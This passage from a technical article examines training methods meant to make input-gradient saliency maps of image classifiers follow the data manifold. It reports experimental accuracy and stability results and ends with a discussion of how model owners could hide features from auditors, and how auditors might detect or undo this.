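If this term is zero, the gradients can be perpendicular only within the tangent space, so at most k nonzero gradients can be perpendicular to one another at any point. In the two-pixel example k = 1, so no second model can satisfy both conditions. This is the correct result because the data contain only one feature.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, one each from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In the training images, each of the four pictures reveals the label. Each of the four test sets keeps only one picture informative and randomizes the others. An ordinary network used only a few pixels of the MNIST digit, so it scored nearly 100 percent on the test set where that digit was informative and around 50 percent, or chance, on the others. The table gives the average over the four test sets,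 using the best model in each group for each test set.

| Training | Number of models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8 | 63.8% |
| Perpendicular gradients | 8 | 63.0% |
| Perpendicular gradients | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Perpendicular gradients and on-manifold loss | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned without the two extra terms | 8 | 84.8% |
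| Trained on data like the test set | – | 85.5% |

Adding the on-manifold loss spread each model's gradient from one or a few pixels to whole regions of the image, even though the networks were fully connected and had no built-in preference for neighboring pixels. The method worked less well with more than 24 models. The estimated dimension of the data was also about 24, which is consistent with the limit of k perpendicular gradients for k-dimensional data.

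The estimate of P came from unlabeled training and test images together, including collages whose four pictures don't all indicate the same label, so the estimated manifold included variations that the training set doesn't contain. Selecting the best model for each test set also requires labeled examples from it. On medical images from a hospital not used in training, adding the on-manifold loss raised the best model's accuracy from 74.6 to 80.3 percent, with models again selected using labeled test examples. The inputs in that experiment were activations of a pretrained network instead of pixels.

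Teney and colleagues report that the on-manifold loss typically didn't affect accuracy on data like the training set, which supports the idea that the normal part is free to change. But the face classifiers in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* lost several points of accuracy as their tangent fraction rose. Whether training can shrink the normal part without losing accuracy depends on how accurate P is and how strongly the training enforces alignment. An inaccurate P also penalizes some tangent directions, which interferes with fitting the labels.

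Teney and colleagues' loss also shrinks when the whole gradient gets shorter, even if its direction doesn't change. *Persistent Classification* (2024) instead uses the ratio ‖∇g‖/‖P∇g‖, which is the reciprocal of the tangent fraction and depends only on the gradient's direction. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes a penalty on the part of the gradient perpendicular to the input vector x. That part equals the normal part only if the data lie on a line through the origin, as in the two-pixel example.

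### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

A saliency map can look clear and still change a lot between nearly identical inputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map A after the network's first block, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

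A + Conv(blur(A))

Here Conv is a convolution that mixes the feature maps at each position without mixing neighboring positions. The researchers measured how concentrated the plain gradient maps were with the Gini index, which is near 1 if a few pixels have almost all the attribution. They also measured relative output stability, which is, despite its name, better when it is lower:

largest value of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

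E is the map, the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Each table cell gives the values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
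| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated on all three datasets. It also made them more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing increased this stability further. But relative output stability got worse, and smoothing only partly restored it, with almost no effect on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues call this a trade-off, in which explanations can change noticeably even when the class scores hardly change.

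Part of the trade-off may come from the measure's formula. Adversarial training makes the scores change less, which reduces the denominator. If two networks' maps both change by 10 percent but one network's scores change half as much, the measure is twice as high for that network. Dividing by E(x) pixel by pixel also inflates the measure for concentrated maps, because they have many pixels near zero. The measure can therefore get worse even when the maps are no less stable.

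Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 points on two datasets and by 25 on ImageNette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4. Such losses suggest what Srinivas and colleagues call excessive robustness, although Bhusal and colleagues didn't measure how the networks react to tangent and normal steps.

Sixty-five graduate students with computer vision experience also rated maps from the three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Their ratings of whether the map gave enough information averaged 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33, respectively. The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the ordinarily trained networks, which were the most accurate. They weren't told which network had produced each map, so the ratings reflect how the maps look, not how reliable the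 classifiers are.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, smooth a different part of the network. They replace the ReLU with a version blurred by a Gaussian and use it throughout training. On four image datasets, the gradients contained less fine-grained noise when the blur was wider. SmoothGrad also removes such noise, but it explains an averaged version of the model, while the plain gradient here explains the model that makes the predictions. Neither form of smoothing specifically targets the normal part, because a sharp edge in a photograph can move along a tangent direction and a picture implanted in the normal part can be smooth.

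### Hidden features and later alterations

Shrinking the normal part can also remove information that an auditor needs, such as the loan model's slope in the gender direction, which is normal to the data. If the bank trains a flexible model on its past decisions with a gradient penalty, the model can reproduce the discrimination with zero slope in the gender direction for every applicant, like the nonlinear version of the loan model. The penalty favors this solution because it fits the decisions equally well with a smaller gradient. Gender would then be missing from the saliency map even if no one meant to hide it. Adversarial training with input changes smaller than 1 allows the same solution, because men and women are 2 apart.

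None of these methods stops an owner who wants to hide something from altering the model afterwards. The extension theorem of Anders and colleagues applies to any smooth model, including one whose gradient is perfectly tangent to the data manifold. The owner can drop the penalty and fine-tune the network with the usual two-term loss. If robust training has made the gradient three times shorter, an implant one third as long can produce the same picture. Heo and colleagues even manipulated Grad-CAM heatmaps, though not input gradients, during adversarial training.

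An auditor can more easily detect an implant in a robust network by taking small steps in normal directions, because the normal part of the network's gradient should be small. But the owner can still confine the implant to a layer around the data manifold that is thinner than those steps.

The auditor would do better if they could run the last stage of training themselves, with a gradient penalty and trusted data. In the two-pixel example, this brings d back to 0 however large the owner's implant is. In a deep network, the result would depend on how long the auditor trains and how much accuracy they are willing to lose.
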